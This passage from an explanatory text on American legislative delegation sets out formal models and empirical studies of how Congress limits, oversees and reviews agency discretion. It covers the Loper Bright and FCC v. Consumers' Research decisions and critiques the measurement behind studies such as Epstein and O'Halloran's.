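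Reports backed by a power of reversal work better alongside a limit on the agency's discretion. With the same agency, the best limit alone gives Congress an expected loss of 0.167, and reports and reversal without a limit happen to give the same loss. Combining them and relaxing the limit from 0.5 to 0.67 reduces the loss to 0.102. The limit helps because reversal stops the agency only when the outcome would be worse than the baseline, so an agency facing a shock of −0.4 could still push the outcome up to 0.4 if the law allowed it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast equate an agency's discretion with whatever no coalition can overturn. Epstein and O'Halloran think Congress may want stricter limits than that, and this result supports their view.

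How a law can constrain an agency also depends on the law's subject. A court can easily check a numerical cap on benzene, but it is much harder to put a number on the "best available technology" for every kind of factory. Even without a number, a procedure can bind the agency, because someone who thinks the agency ignored one of the factors listed in the Clean Water Act can sue.

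## Oversight and review after the agency acts

Lawsuits, audits and hearings mostly come after an agency has acted. A legislature that expects these checks to work can delegate to agencies it would otherwise avoid, as long as the reviewer can tell a policy that offsets the shock from one that serves the agency's bias.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to find out what agencies are doing. In *police patrols*, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work for problems, as in a yearly audit of discharge permits. With *fire alarms*, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in when somebody does, for example by holding a hearing after a paper mill complains about its permit.

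According to Wikisum's student notes on McCubbins and Schwartz, the article argues that Congress rationally prefers alarms and is not neglecting its duty. Alarms take less of legislators' time than patrols. They also suit vague laws, because a legislator reading an agency's files may not recognise a violation of the "best available technology" standard until someone harmed by it objects. But Hall and Miler (2008) point out that complaint procedures sometimes work only if individual legislators intervene, and that scholars know much less about decisions to intervene than about the procedures.

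### What a check is worth

Suppose the legislature delegates fully, then checks a random share q of the agency's decisions and corrects each of those to its own ideal point. It loses a² on the decisions it doesn't check and nothing on the others, so its expected loss is (1 − q)a². It therefore delegates when

a < σ / √(1 − q)

With σ² = 1/3, the cut-off bias for delegation is 0.577 without checks and 0.816 if the legislature checks half of all decisions. These checks reduce the expected loss from an agency with a bias of 0.7 from 0.49 to 0.245, so the legislature would delegate to it only with the checks in place.

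As with the court in the example about drafting effort, though, random checks leave the best limit on discretion at R − a.

Now suppose each check adds 0.2 to the legislature's loss. Checking a decision removes the loss of a² caused by the agency's bias, so the legislature checks every decision if the bias is above about 0.447 and none if it is lower. Its loss never exceeds 0.2, which is less than the 0.333 it loses by acting alone, so it would delegate to any agency, however biased. But giving discretion to an agency above the threshold serves no purpose, because the legislature remakes every decision. Such an agency is useful only because its files make the shock easier to discover.

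If the legislature could discover the shock before anyone acted, at the same loss of 0.2, it could set policy itself without needing the files. It would then gain from delegating only to agencies with a bias below 0.447. The rise to 0.816 therefore depends on investigation being easier after the agency has done its work. That is plausible for a wastewater rule with a long technical record, but less so for a decision that legislators could have researched just as well themselves.

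The calculation also implies that legislators should watch ideologically distant agencies more closely. Lowande tested this in *Who Polices the Administrative State?* using agencies' logs of their correspondence with members of Congress. The change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama shifted agencies' politics, but Lowande found that ideological disagreement had little effect on oversight. Committee roles and narrow district interests mattered more. This fits fire-alarm oversight better than police-patrol oversight, since a member who writes to an agency for a constituent is responding to a complaint.

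How much Congress oversees agencies is also hard to measure. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, found that oversight hearings by one major House committee fell substantially from the late 1980s. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used a broader definition of oversight and found much more of it, and in more forms, than scholars had considered. Fewer hearings may therefore mean only that members have turned to letters and phone calls.

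### Why rare punishments prove little

In these examples the agency does what it wants and waits to see whether anyone corrects it. A penalty can make it comply in advance. Suppose the agency has a bias of 0.5 and loses an extra 1 if a check finds that it disobeyed the legislature. If it complies, it loses 0.25 because the outcome is 0 instead of the 0.5 it prefers. If it disobeys, it loses 1.25 when the legislature checks and nothing otherwise. It therefore complies if the chance of a check is at least one in five.

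| Chance of a check | Outcome the agency chooses | Share of decisions punished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.19 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.2 or more | 0 | none |

No punishment occurs in either the first row, where the legislature has no control, or the last, where it has complete control. Weingast and Moran raised this problem in the dispute over abdication, and Epstein and O'Halloran call it *observational equivalence*. More punishment can even accompany weaker control, as in the third row compared with the last.

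In the last row, the legislature should also give the agency wider discretion. The agency now uses its discretion only to offset the shock, so it needs a limit of R to offset the largest shocks. When R = 1, the best limit rises from 0.5 to 1. The penalty has this effect because, unlike a random correction, it depends on what the agency does.

But a legislature that never finds violations has an incentive to stop checking. Suppose a check reduces the legislature's payoff by 0.05 and the legislature can't commit to making it. If the agency always complied, the legislature would stop checking, and the agency would then start to disobey. In equilibrium, the agency disobeys a fifth of the time and the legislature checks a fifth of the time, so it punishes 4 percent of decisions. Its expected loss is 0.05, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to checking at that rate. Alarms help because the paper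 mill will keep reading the agency's rules even if Congress stops.

Groups can also raise false alarms. Suppose the legislature cannot verify complaints and punishes the agency whenever a group makes one, and that 30 percent of the agency's departures from the legislature's wishes lead to a complaint. The agency complies as long as groups complain about no more than 12.5 percent of its faithful decisions. Above that rate, complying reduces its risk of punishment too little to be worth giving up the policy it wants. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) traces much of the disagreement about delegation to opposite assumptions about whether oversight works. Some scholars assume that experts will always mislead legislators, and others that oversight is enough to prevent it.

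A recent dispute over patrols shows why observational equivalence matters. The Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* recounts that President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate the agencies they work in. The budget research group CBPP (2025) reported that few inspectors general published investigations of alleged misconduct during the administration's first nine months. This could be because there was little misconduct to report or because inspectors feared for their jobs. CBPP favours the second explanation, citing allegations in the press that would normally have prompted an investigation.

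Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* examines how agencies behave after congressional oversight. He assembled more than 14,000 agency infractions and compared those that led to congressional hearings with similar ones that didn't. He found that oversight had a significant effect on agencies' behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress has no control. Committees choose which infractions to investigate, though, so the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show.

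### Agencies that work for the reviewer

Many reviewers can block an agency's rule but cannot write a replacement. Judges can strike down a rule, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office, can send major proposals back to an agency indefinitely. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models a reviewer of this kind that sees only some of the agency's effort. The budget office, for instance, can judge a cost-benefit analysis but may not know how carefully the agency consulted fishermen.

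Suppose effort e of either kind, visible or hidden, adds 2√e to a rule's quality, and the agency's payoff is quality minus total effort. Without a reviewer, the agency puts 1 into each kind and produces quality of 4. A reviewer who prefers the existing policy to any rule below 5 will demand more visible effort. The agency raises its visible effort to 2.25 and leaves its hidden effort at 1. Quality reaches 5, the reviewer's minimum, but an even split would have achieved the same quality with total effort of 3.125 instead of 3.25.

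If the reviewer insists on quality of 6, the agency needs visible effort of 4 and its payoff falls to 1. An agency that values the existing policy at 1.2 would give up. An even split between visible and hidden effort would also have produced quality of 6, with a payoff of 1.5, so the agency gives up a rule that would have met the reviewer's standard and left the agency better off. The agency would gladly show the reviewer its hidden work if it could, so Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson recommend making reviewers more expert and disclosure easier, and see little use in forcing agencies to disclose.

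They also find that the best reviewer need not be an ally. If the agency's main fault is laziness, society does better with a reviewer who is more hostile to regulation than society is, as long as the agency doesn't give up. If the main fault is bias, a veto improves welfare only when it deters regulation altogether. Society would then do at least as well by banning regulation or abolishing the review. Review helps much less here than in the 0.816 example, because there the reviewer could replace a biased policy with a better one.

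In *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, Bubb and Warren argue that presidents appoint agency heads more extreme than themselves because biased heads put more work into gathering information. In their account, presidents then have someone more moderate review the heads' decisions to limit the harm this bias can do.

A simplified example shows why the two go together. Suppose a proposed rule has a 40 percent chance of being worth 1 to the president and is otherwise worth −1. Finding out which lowers the agency's payoff by 0.5. An unbiased agency would gain only 0.4 from finding out, before subtracting the 0.5, so it doesn't find out and issues no rule. Now suppose the agency gets an extra 0.5 from any rule. Without review, it would gain 0.3 by issuing the rule blindly and 0.6 by finding out first, again before subtracting the 0.5. The difference is too small to justify the effort, so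 it issues the rule blindly and the president loses 0.2 on average. If a reviewer rejects any rule that lacks evidence, the agency can no longer gain 0.3 by issuing the rule blindly. It then finds out whether the rule is good, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the president gains 0.4 on average.

If reviewers can't recognise real evidence, the agency will pretend to have found some, and close supervision may be worse than none. Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* describes stronger accountability as the most familiar remedy for agents who pursue their own interests, but it can also lead an agency to ignore what it knows. Suppose legislators think a strict standard is probably right and will cut an agency's budget for choosing a lax one, without waiting for the results. An agency that fears the cut will choose the strict standard even when it knows the lax one is better. The legislature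 then gets the policy it would have guessed itself, without the benefit of the expertise it delegated to obtain.

### Courts as reviewers

From 1984 to 2024, American courts limited their own review of agencies under *Chevron deference*, named after a Supreme Court decision. A court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Vague wording therefore gave the agency some discretion even if Congress had not explicitly granted it. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

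The model suggests when this would make Congress less willing to delegate. Suppose a court replaces a share q of the agency's policies with its own reading of the law, fixed at policy j. Judges don't know the shock, so each replacement gives the legislature an expected loss of j² + σ². The legislature then delegates when

a² < σ² − qj² / (1 − q)

If judges read the law exactly as the legislature would (j = 0), the cut-off stays at 0.577, whereas checks by an informed legislature raised it to 0.816. If j is 0.3 and judges replace half the policies, the cut-off falls to 0.493. In both cases, the court increases the expected loss from every agency that was worth delegating to. The court does more good when it enforces a limit that Congress wrote, because an agency can ignore a limit that no one enforces.

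*Loper Bright* still allows that second role. The Court said that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency discretion, which judges must then respect within constitutional limits (quoted in Chafetz 2024). Chafetz argued in testimony to a House committee that this covers laws telling an agency to regulate "appropriately" or "reasonably". The Clean Water Act's open-ended list of factors seems to give the agency this kind of discretion. The Court also left in place its earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

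A year later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court considered how much discretion Congress may give agencies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets the Federal Communications Commission collect contributions from telephone companies to pay for universal service, and sets no maximum. According to SCOTUSblog, a federal appeals court had called the contributions a "misbegotten tax" and objected to both the commission's power and a private company's role in setting the amounts. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025).

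In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected the argument that laws raising revenue must contain a numerical limit (The Daily Signal, *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*). Congress had done enough by requiring the money to be "sufficient" for programmes whose purposes and beneficiaries it had described. Congress can therefore leave d without a number. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case notes that the Court has used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

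Together, the two decisions let Congress grant agencies wide discretion but make it riskier to do so through vague laws. This may reverse one effect of weak legislative capacity. A legislature with few staff tended to give agencies more freedom because limits were hard to write. If it now has to spell out that freedom as well, a badly drafted law may leave the decision to judges instead.

### How agencies and Congress have responded

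The change has affected agencies first. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Future is Loper Bright* cites a survey in which lower courts applying the decision invalidated new rules almost 84 percent of the time. That figure covers only challenged rules, some of which would have failed under *Chevron* too. In April 2025, the president issued a memorandum telling agencies to look for existing regulations that might conflict with *Loper Bright* and consider repealing them. So although the decision restricts agencies, a president who dislikes his predecessors' rules can use it to pursue his own policies.

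Congress has done less. In 2024, as JD Supra's *The Chevron Doctrine Part II* reports, a House committee chair demanded information about recent rules, and Representative August Pfluger introduced a bill to restrict agencies to regulations that Congress had explicitly authorised. Twenty Republican senators formed the Post-Chevron Working Group to plan a response. Its chairman, Eric Schmitt, complained in the *Post Chevron Working Group Report* (2025) that Congress had "sat on its hands". Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) reports that by August 2026 no chamber, committee or drafting office had yet taken up the Court's invitation to delegate expressly, and proposes standard wording that committees could use.

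Both complaints come from people campaigning for Congress to do more, and neither is a systematic count of new laws. If the complaints are right, one possible reason is that Congress lacks capacity. Dudley (2025) advised a Senate committee that Congress should give agencies clearer principles and factors to consider, and agreed with an earlier recommendation that Congress would probably need more resources to do so.

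## Epstein and O'Halloran's test on postwar American laws

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the three propositions from their model by scoring the discretion in 257 major laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. Researchers cannot check the formula d = R − a directly because American statutes rarely state how far an agency may depart from a baseline policy. The scores vary in the directions that the ally principle and the uncertainty principle predict. But the effects are modest, and the proxies for disagreement and uncertainty are rough enough that other explanations remain possible.

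### Scoring a law

The sample starts from the 267 enactments listed in political scientist David Mayhew's book *Divided We Govern*. Mayhew picked laws that the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* had singled out in their year-end reviews, and others that historians and observers later judged important. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992. They dropped treaties, constitutional amendments, and any law without an adequate summary in *Congressional Quarterly*.

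For each law they counted the major provisions in the summary, and how many of those gave discretionary authority to the executive. The share that did so is the *delegation ratio*, r. They also checked which of fourteen types of constraint appeared anywhere in the law. The list includes spending caps, expiry dates, exemptions for particular groups, required reports and hearings, rights of appeal, outside audits, and a veto for Congress over the agency's rules. If m of the fourteen types are present, then

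discretion index = r − r × (m/14)

Suppose a water law has 40 major provisions, and 16 of them let the Environmental Protection Agency decide something. The delegation ratio is 0.40. If the law contains seven of the fourteen types of constraint, the index is half the delegation ratio, or 0.20. With no constraints the index would be 0.40, and with all fourteen it would be zero.

### Which laws delegate

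The average law scores 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.16. About 28 percent of its provisions delegate authority, and it contains four or five types of constraint. Only nine laws score above 0.5, and 25 delegate nothing.

Some of those 25, such as the act that made Martin Luther King's birthday a holiday, gave the executive little to decide. Others were long and technical. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 had 71 major provisions and the tax cut of 1981 had 80, and none of these provisions delegated authority. Several increases in Social Security and the minimum wage are also among the 25. Laws on defence, health and the environment are at the high end of the scale. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1966 score 0.57, and a 1969 change to the military draft scores 1.

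Congress writes detailed laws on taxes, pensions and wages, which are among the most contentious issues it handles. This is some evidence against the view that it delegates mainly to avoid hard choices. But members can also win credit for benefits in these areas, so the pattern doesn't show that expertise drives delegation elsewhere.

Average discretion was high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s, and it fell over the whole period. The delegation ratio stayed fairly constant, so the decline came from constraints, which Congress added in greater variety over time. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that the decline partly explains the academic dispute over abdication, since Lowi wrote at the end of the 1960s, when discretion was near its peak.

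### Testing the three propositions

Epstein and O'Halloran then ran six regressions. Each related the index to one measure of conflict between the branches, one measure of complexity, and the position of the House committee that reported the bill.

Epstein and O'Halloran measured conflict by either *divided government*, meaning that the president's party did not control both chambers, or the opposition's share of seats. For the committee, they measured the gap between its majority-party members and the majority party as a whole, using scores that place members of Congress on a liberal–conservative scale. They used three proxies for complexity: how many hearings the committee usually held, how many of those were for oversight, and how many agencies and subjects the committee covered.

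The table shows the range of results across the six regressions. The last two columns convert each coefficient into the effect of a typical change, which is a switch from unified to divided government in the first row and a rise of one standard deviation in the others.

| Predictor | Coefficient | t-statistic | Effect on the index | Effect in standard deviations of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
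| Divided government | −0.04 | −2.90 to −3.12 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Opposition seat share | −0.17 to −0.18 | −2.50 to −2.66 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Committee's distance | 0.27 to 0.39 | 2.60 to 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Hearings | 0.001 | 4.89 to 4.92 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Oversight hearings | 0.01 | 3.99 to 4.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Scope of jurisdiction | 0.01 | 5.00 to 5.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

(The published coefficients for complexity have only one significant digit, so the true effects in the last three rows could be half as large or half as large again.)

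All the estimated effects have the signs the model predicts. Divided government lowers discretion by 4 points on a scale of 100, or about a fifth of the average law's discretion, although Epstein and O'Halloran describe this as a 4 percent decrease. In the invented water law, it would mean about three fewer delegating provisions, or one or two more types of constraint. The difference is real but much smaller than the gap between a typical tax law and a typical environmental law. Even going from the smallest opposition share of seats in the period to the largest lowers the discretion index by only 0.05 or 0.06.

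The 1999 article's wording of the committee prediction is muddled. It states that Congress delegates more when the committee and the floor conflict, but also that Congress delegates less when the committee is an outlier. The model implies the first, because a floor that distrusts its committee relies more on the agency, and the positive coefficient is consistent with this. For example, members of the House Agriculture Committee favour farm interests much more than the average representative does, and the committee's laws give the executive considerable authority.

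This result supports the theory because it is hard to explain as a simple contest between Congress and the president. However, the measure compares the committee's majority members with their own party, whereas the model compares the whole committee with the median legislator. A committee can be typical of its party and still be some distance from the median legislator.

### Party control as a measure of distance

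The divided-government measure treats every president from the other party as equally distant from Congress and has the same value for every law passed in the same Congress. The regressions have 292 observations (more than the number of laws, because a law that went to several committees counts more than once), but the period covers only 23 Congresses. Laws passed by the same Congress share a president, an economy and public concerns. Epstein and O'Halloran report robust standard errors but mention no adjustment for these shared conditions, so the t-statistic of −2.90 probably overstates the strength of the evidence on party control.

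A bigger problem is that the regressions include no control for time. Government was divided throughout 1981–1992, when discretion was low and constraints were common. If Congress had come to write more constraints for some other reason, such as distrust of the presidency after Watergate, the estimated effect of divided government would include part of that change. A steady decline in discretion from the 1960s would also produce two of the exceptions that Epstein and O'Halloran point out. Congress gave Jimmy Carter, whose party controlled both chambers, less discretion than the party balance would suggest, and it gave Richard Nixon, who faced Democratic majorities in both, more in his first two years. The high scores under unified government also depend heavily on the Kennedy and Johnson years, when Congress was creating many new programmes.

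Mayhew's selection method changed at about the same time. The books he used to judge laws in hindsight covered only the period up to the early 1980s, so later laws made the list mainly because journalists at the time thought them important. It isn't obvious in which direction this would shift the results.

### What the index misses

The index counts the provisions that delegate but doesn't measure how much freedom each one gives, which is what the model is about. A provision that lets officials set price supports between sixty and ninety percent of parity adds the same amount to the index as one that allows only seventy-four to seventy-six. If Congress responded to a hostile president by narrowing every range in a law without removing any, the delegation ratio would not change.

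The index also weights the fourteen types of constraint equally, so an annual reporting requirement lowers it as much as a congressional veto over every rule. Each type counts only once, so a second veto doesn't lower the index further. A reporting requirement always lowers the index, although in some of the earlier models a report backed by a power of reversal makes it safe to give an agency a looser limit.

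Counting each type of constraint only once also tends to give longer laws lower scores. Suppose Congress had passed the invented water law as two separate laws, each with 20 provisions of which 8 delegate. If one law contained four of the seven types of constraint and the other contained the remaining three, they would score 0.29 and 0.31. The same text would then average 0.30 instead of 0.20, a difference more than twice the estimated effect of divided government. So if divided governments tend to combine measures into bigger bills, part of the −0.04 could come from the counting method. If laws were getting longer, part of the measured rise in constraints over time would also come from the counting method.

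Relying on summaries also introduces some error. One of the 25 laws coded as having no delegation is the 1970 cigarette act, even though it left later advertising rules to the Federal Trade Commission. The summary may have left this out, or the coders may have regarded it as a power the commission already had. Random mistakes like this would make the estimates noisier without creating a false pattern.

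### Hearings as a measure of uncertainty

The evidence for the uncertainty principle has the largest t-statistics, but it arguably rests on the weakest measures. A committee might hold many hearings because its subject is hard to understand, or because members disagree and legislators can learn from hearings who supports or opposes a bill. Disagreement between the branches ought to reduce discretion, which would hide some of the effect of complexity.

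Oversight hearings have a worse problem, because delegation can cause them even if complexity has nothing to do with it. A committee that has given agencies a lot of authority has more to oversee. The same goes for scope of jurisdiction, since a committee responsible for many agencies will write many laws that give agencies something to do. The correlations between the three proxies (0.63 between scope and hearings, and 0.59 between scope and oversight hearings) are therefore only mildly reassuring.

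The positive coefficient on hearings fits the model only if hearings mostly reflect how hard the subject was to begin with. In the model, the floor can give the agency less discretion when a trustworthy committee learns about the shock. Hearings are one way that committees learn, so if hearings worked well, more of them should lead to less delegation on a subject of given difficulty.

### Laws that never passed

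The sample contains only laws that Congress enacted. When a hostile president blocks a bill to take back an agency's authority, as in Volden's account, the agency keeps its discretion, but the blocked bill is not counted in the index. The scores therefore measure the discretion in new laws, which can differ a lot from the total discretion that agencies hold.

It is hard to tell in which direction leaving out failed bills biases the estimates. Under divided government, the bills that Congress and the president disagree about most are the most likely to fail. The bills that pass would tend to be ones on which the two are fairly close, so Congress can delegate with less risk. That would make the true effect of disagreement larger than 0.04. But divided governments might also pass a different mix of laws, with more on taxes and fewer creating new agencies, and then the coefficient would partly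 reflect subject matter. Mayhew found that divided and unified governments passed similar numbers of important laws, which makes the problem less worrying, though the laws could still differ in subject.

### Public attention

The regressions don't account for how much attention voters are paying. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, matched 247 of the laws to Gallup surveys that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the nation. The surveys measure attention to each of 19 policy issues. Lavertu used the delegation ratio alone, so the weighting of constraints doesn't affect the results.

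By one measure, laws on low-attention issues contained 48 percent more delegating provisions than laws on high-attention ones. Attention predicted delegation far better than the usual measures of party division and legislative conflict did. The relationship came mostly from lasting differences between issues, and less from how much attention an issue was getting when the law passed.

Building on Terry Moe's work, Lavertu favours the explanation that organised groups plan ahead. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis, left most of its details to regulators. An association of consumer banks stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the rule-writing, when the public would have lost interest. Groups that expect voters to keep watching have more to fear from what officials might do later, so they want the details fixed in the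 statute. Lavertu acknowledges that the data don't show what any group expected. Legislators may instead write detailed laws on popular subjects because they can more easily claim credit for them. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians delegate the most visible issues to avoid blame.

The basic model doesn't predict this result. If voters' attention makes a legislature care w times as much about the outcome, its losses from the agency's bias and from its own ignorance both grow by a factor of w, and the comparison between a² and σ² stays the same. Attention matters once delegation has a fixed benefit b, such as saved time. The legislature then delegates when

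a² < σ² + b/w

With σ² = 1/3 and b = 0.2, the cut-off bias is 0.73 for an ordinary issue and 0.62 for one that matters four times as much. So a legislature that delegates partly for convenience will keep a larger share of important decisions than of ordinary ones, and Lavertu's result is some evidence that legislatures have such motives.

This threatens the uncertainty principle more than the ally principle. Party control is the same for every law in a given Congress, so it cannot explain why tax laws differ from clean air laws. The proxies for complexity are supposed to explain that difference, and they too mostly capture lasting differences between subjects. Issues that few people follow may often be the technical ones, in which case hearings and inattention would pick out the same laws. Tax helps tell them apart because it is highly technical and most voters have a stake in it. *Congressional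 Quarterly*'s summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 lists 136 major provisions, only three of which delegate substantive authority.

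## Later tests in the United States federal government

In *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021) searched significant laws from 1947 to 2016, checked them against a database of agencies' regulatory activity, and found that more than 99 percent delegated authority to agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 laws and found that about a tenth delegated nothing. Because nearly all major laws delegate some authority, whether a law delegates at all is a poor test of the ally principle. Researchers have to measure how much discretion agencies get and how far those agencies' policy preferences are from those of Congress.

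Epstein and O'Halloran's reliance on summaries probably explains part of the difference between the two counts. In *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) checked the text of two laws with extreme scores. The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 scored zero, although it let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacant jobs between agencies largely as he saw fit. A 1961 appropriation for Latin American development got the highest possible score, which implies no constraints, although its text limited the interest rates on loans it funded.

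### Money and instructions

The committees that write Congress's annual appropriations bills also issue reports in which they instruct agencies on how to use the money. These reports aren't law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees will decide next year's budget. Bolton and Thrower measure an agency's discretion as its new budget authority, in millions of 2009 dollars, divided by the number of report pages devoted to it. An agency with $2 billion and 10 pages of instructions scores 200, while one with the same budget and 20 pages scores 100.

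They calculated this for each agency and chamber for fiscal years 1980 to 2013, then compared years when the president's party controlled the chamber with years when it didn't. Partisan disagreement lowered discretion by 16 to 24 percent, depending on the controls. The text of their 2015 draft gives 19 to 28 percent, but it treats coefficients on a logarithmic scale as percentages. A published version followed in 2019. At the smallest estimate, a typical agency's discretion falls from about $134 million per page to $113 million.

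Most of these regressions compare each agency with itself in other years, so lasting differences in complexity between areas such as tax collection and pollution control can't produce the result. The veto that matters in Volden's account doesn't apply here, because a committee can add instructions to a report without the president's signature. *Gridlock, Bureaucratic Control, and Non-Statutory Policymaking in Congress* (Bolton 2022) examines such reports from 1923 to 2019 as a way for Congress to constrain the executive branch when legislation is gridlocked.

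The most persuasive evidence is the difference between agencies. Disagreement lowered discretion by about 22 percent for the agencies most directly under the president's control, but made practically no difference for the most independent ones, such as the Federal Communications Commission. The ally principle predicts this, since a change of president matters less to Congress if he doesn't control the agency. A general change in how committees wrote reports would presumably have affected both kinds of agency. The estimated difference is fairly imprecise, though.

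The ratio also doesn't distinguish between cutting the money and lengthening the instructions. A chamber that only wanted to spend 16 percent less on an opposing president's agencies would produce the smallest estimate without adding any instructions. Money is also an imperfect measure of authority. Writing a wastewater standard costs less than building a warship but probably leaves the agency more to decide. Nor does an appropriation determine how much an agency spends. The Niskanen Center's *Who now directs spending*, an interview with Kevin Angell of the University of Chicago, reports that presidents found ways not to spend money they had never requested, even after Congress passed controls to stop this.

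As in Epstein and O'Halloran's test, the estimates are probably less precise than they look. The roughly 3,700 observations contain only 68 measurements of party disagreement, one for each chamber and year, and the standard errors don't account for other factors that affected all agencies in the same year.

### Placing agencies on the same line as Congress

Using party control to measure distance also places every agency under one president equally far from Congress. *Separated Powers in the United States* (Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues, 2012) measured each agency's distance by asking federal executives how they would have voted in Congress.

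A survey in 2007 and 2008 asked 7,448 administrators and programme managers about 14 votes that the House or Senate had taken in 2006, and a third replied. A statistical model gives each vote a dividing point on a left–right line, with people on one side more likely to vote yes. Members of Congress voted on the same 14 questions and on many others, which helps to locate the dividing points. A respondent's answers then show roughly where she belongs on the line. Four bills voted on in both chambers allow members of the House and Senate to be placed on the same line.

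On this scale the median House Democrat was at −1.02, the median House Republican at 0.86, and President George W. Bush at 0.85. The median career executive was at −0.05 and the median political appointee at 0.30. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board were among the most liberal agencies, while the military services and the Department of Homeland Security were among the most conservative.

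An agency's position depends on whose views count, a difficulty Jo raised with a model of a head and a staff. Clinton and colleagues tried both a simple average of everyone who replied and an average that weights appointees and career staff by how much influence people in the agency say each group has. Appointees get an average weight of 0.56. With that weight, if an agency's appointees are at 0.30 and its career staff at −0.05, the agency's position is about 0.15. A simple average would be close to the career staff's position, because they are far more numerous. The two measures correlate only moderately across agencies, at 0.70.

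The estimates also allow a rough check of Jo's overshooting prediction, that a president facing a liberal staff should appoint an especially conservative head. Bush doesn't seem to have done this. Across 26 agencies, those with more liberal staff tended to have slightly more liberal appointees, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. Appointees may have sought jobs in agencies they liked.

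The survey avoided questions about the agencies' own work so that officials would have no reason to answer strategically. But a water regulator's opinions on taxes or foreign policy may be a poor guide to how strict she would make a wastewater standard.

### A test of acquired expertise

Clinton and colleagues used their estimates to test Gailmard and Patty's theory that discretion gives officials a reason to become experts. They took the theory to predict that Congress gives a moderately distant agency more discretion than a close one, but that discretion falls once the distance becomes too great. The first part of that reading is open to question, because in Gailmard and Patty's model, the more biased an official is, the less discretion the legislature gives him once he has become an expert.

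Clinton and colleagues matched each law in a sample of 207 from the 2005–06 Congress to one main agency and used the law's length as an inverse measure of discretion, assuming that longer laws contain more instructions. As they had predicted, the logarithm of the word count fell with distance at first and then rose. In their main version, estimated discretion is greatest about 0.5 from the House median, so an agency at around −0.15 would get more discretion than one that agreed with the House.

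They describe the effects as small, with 3.5 percent fewer words at the average distance than at zero. Their coefficients, −14.31 on distance and 14.46 on distance squared, don't seem to support this. If the outcome is the natural logarithm of word count, they imply a fall of 3.5 log units from zero distance to the turning point, or about 97 percent fewer words. Agreement with an agency seems unlikely to make a law more than thirty times as long, so the shape of the curve may depend on a few agencies. The evidence is also weakest when the estimates weight appointees and staff by influence, which is arguably the best measure of who controls an agency.

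Taken at face value, the result contradicts the ally principle for fairly close agencies and supports it for distant ones. But a law may be short because its subject is simple. Clinton and colleagues adjust for policy area, which only partly solves this problem, because a one-page law naming a post office and a long law reorganising the postal service could easily fall in the same area.

### Every bill in two Congresses

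In *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation* (2022), Bussing, Lerner and Spell trained a neural network to recognise delegation in the text of bills. Human readers labelled about 2,100 sections by whether each gave an agency something to do. After the network trained on these examples, human readers labelled the sections it had classified with the least confidence, and it was trained again. Early versions often missed delegations to the attorney general, because the heads of departments in the first examples were all called "secretary". The final version agreed with human readers on about 90 percent of the sections held back for testing.

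They applied it to every version of every bill in the Congresses of 2007–08 and 2009–10. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, while the presidency passed from Bush to Barack Obama. If delegation depends on party control, the share of a bill's sections that delegate authority should have risen when Obama took office.

Under unified government, delegation rose slightly in bills that passed the Senate, but the evidence for this was weak. There was no detectable rise in bills that passed the House or in enacted laws. The estimate for enacted laws is precise enough to suggest that any rise was small. On the standard scale for this kind of regression, if a law would otherwise delegate in 40 percent of its sections, unified government is unlikely to have raised that share by more than about two percentage points.

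Bussing and colleagues conclude that Congress looks for allies among agencies and pays less attention to who is president. For each bill, they used Clinton and colleagues' estimates to calculate the average ideology of the agencies to which it delegated, then measured how far that average was from the median Democrat. Bills delegated less when the distance was larger. An enacted law that would otherwise delegate in 40 percent of its sections would delegate in about 35 percent if the agencies were half a unit further away.

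Party control did matter somewhat for agencies more open to political review. The shift to unified government raised delegation to them, relative to more independent agencies, in bills that passed the House and in bills that passed the Senate. This resembles Bolton and Thrower's finding about insulation, but the increase was not statistically clear in enacted laws.

These results depend on a single change of president, which came during a financial crisis. A larger problem is that Democrats controlled Congress the whole time. Nearly every agency was to the right of the median Democrat, so the more distant agencies were also the more conservative ones. Conservative agencies also do different work, and Congress may write defence bills differently from environmental ones for reasons unrelated to ideology. Adjusting for broad policy area removes only part of that difference. The study also measures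 legislators and agencies with different sets of scores, which it treats as roughly comparable.

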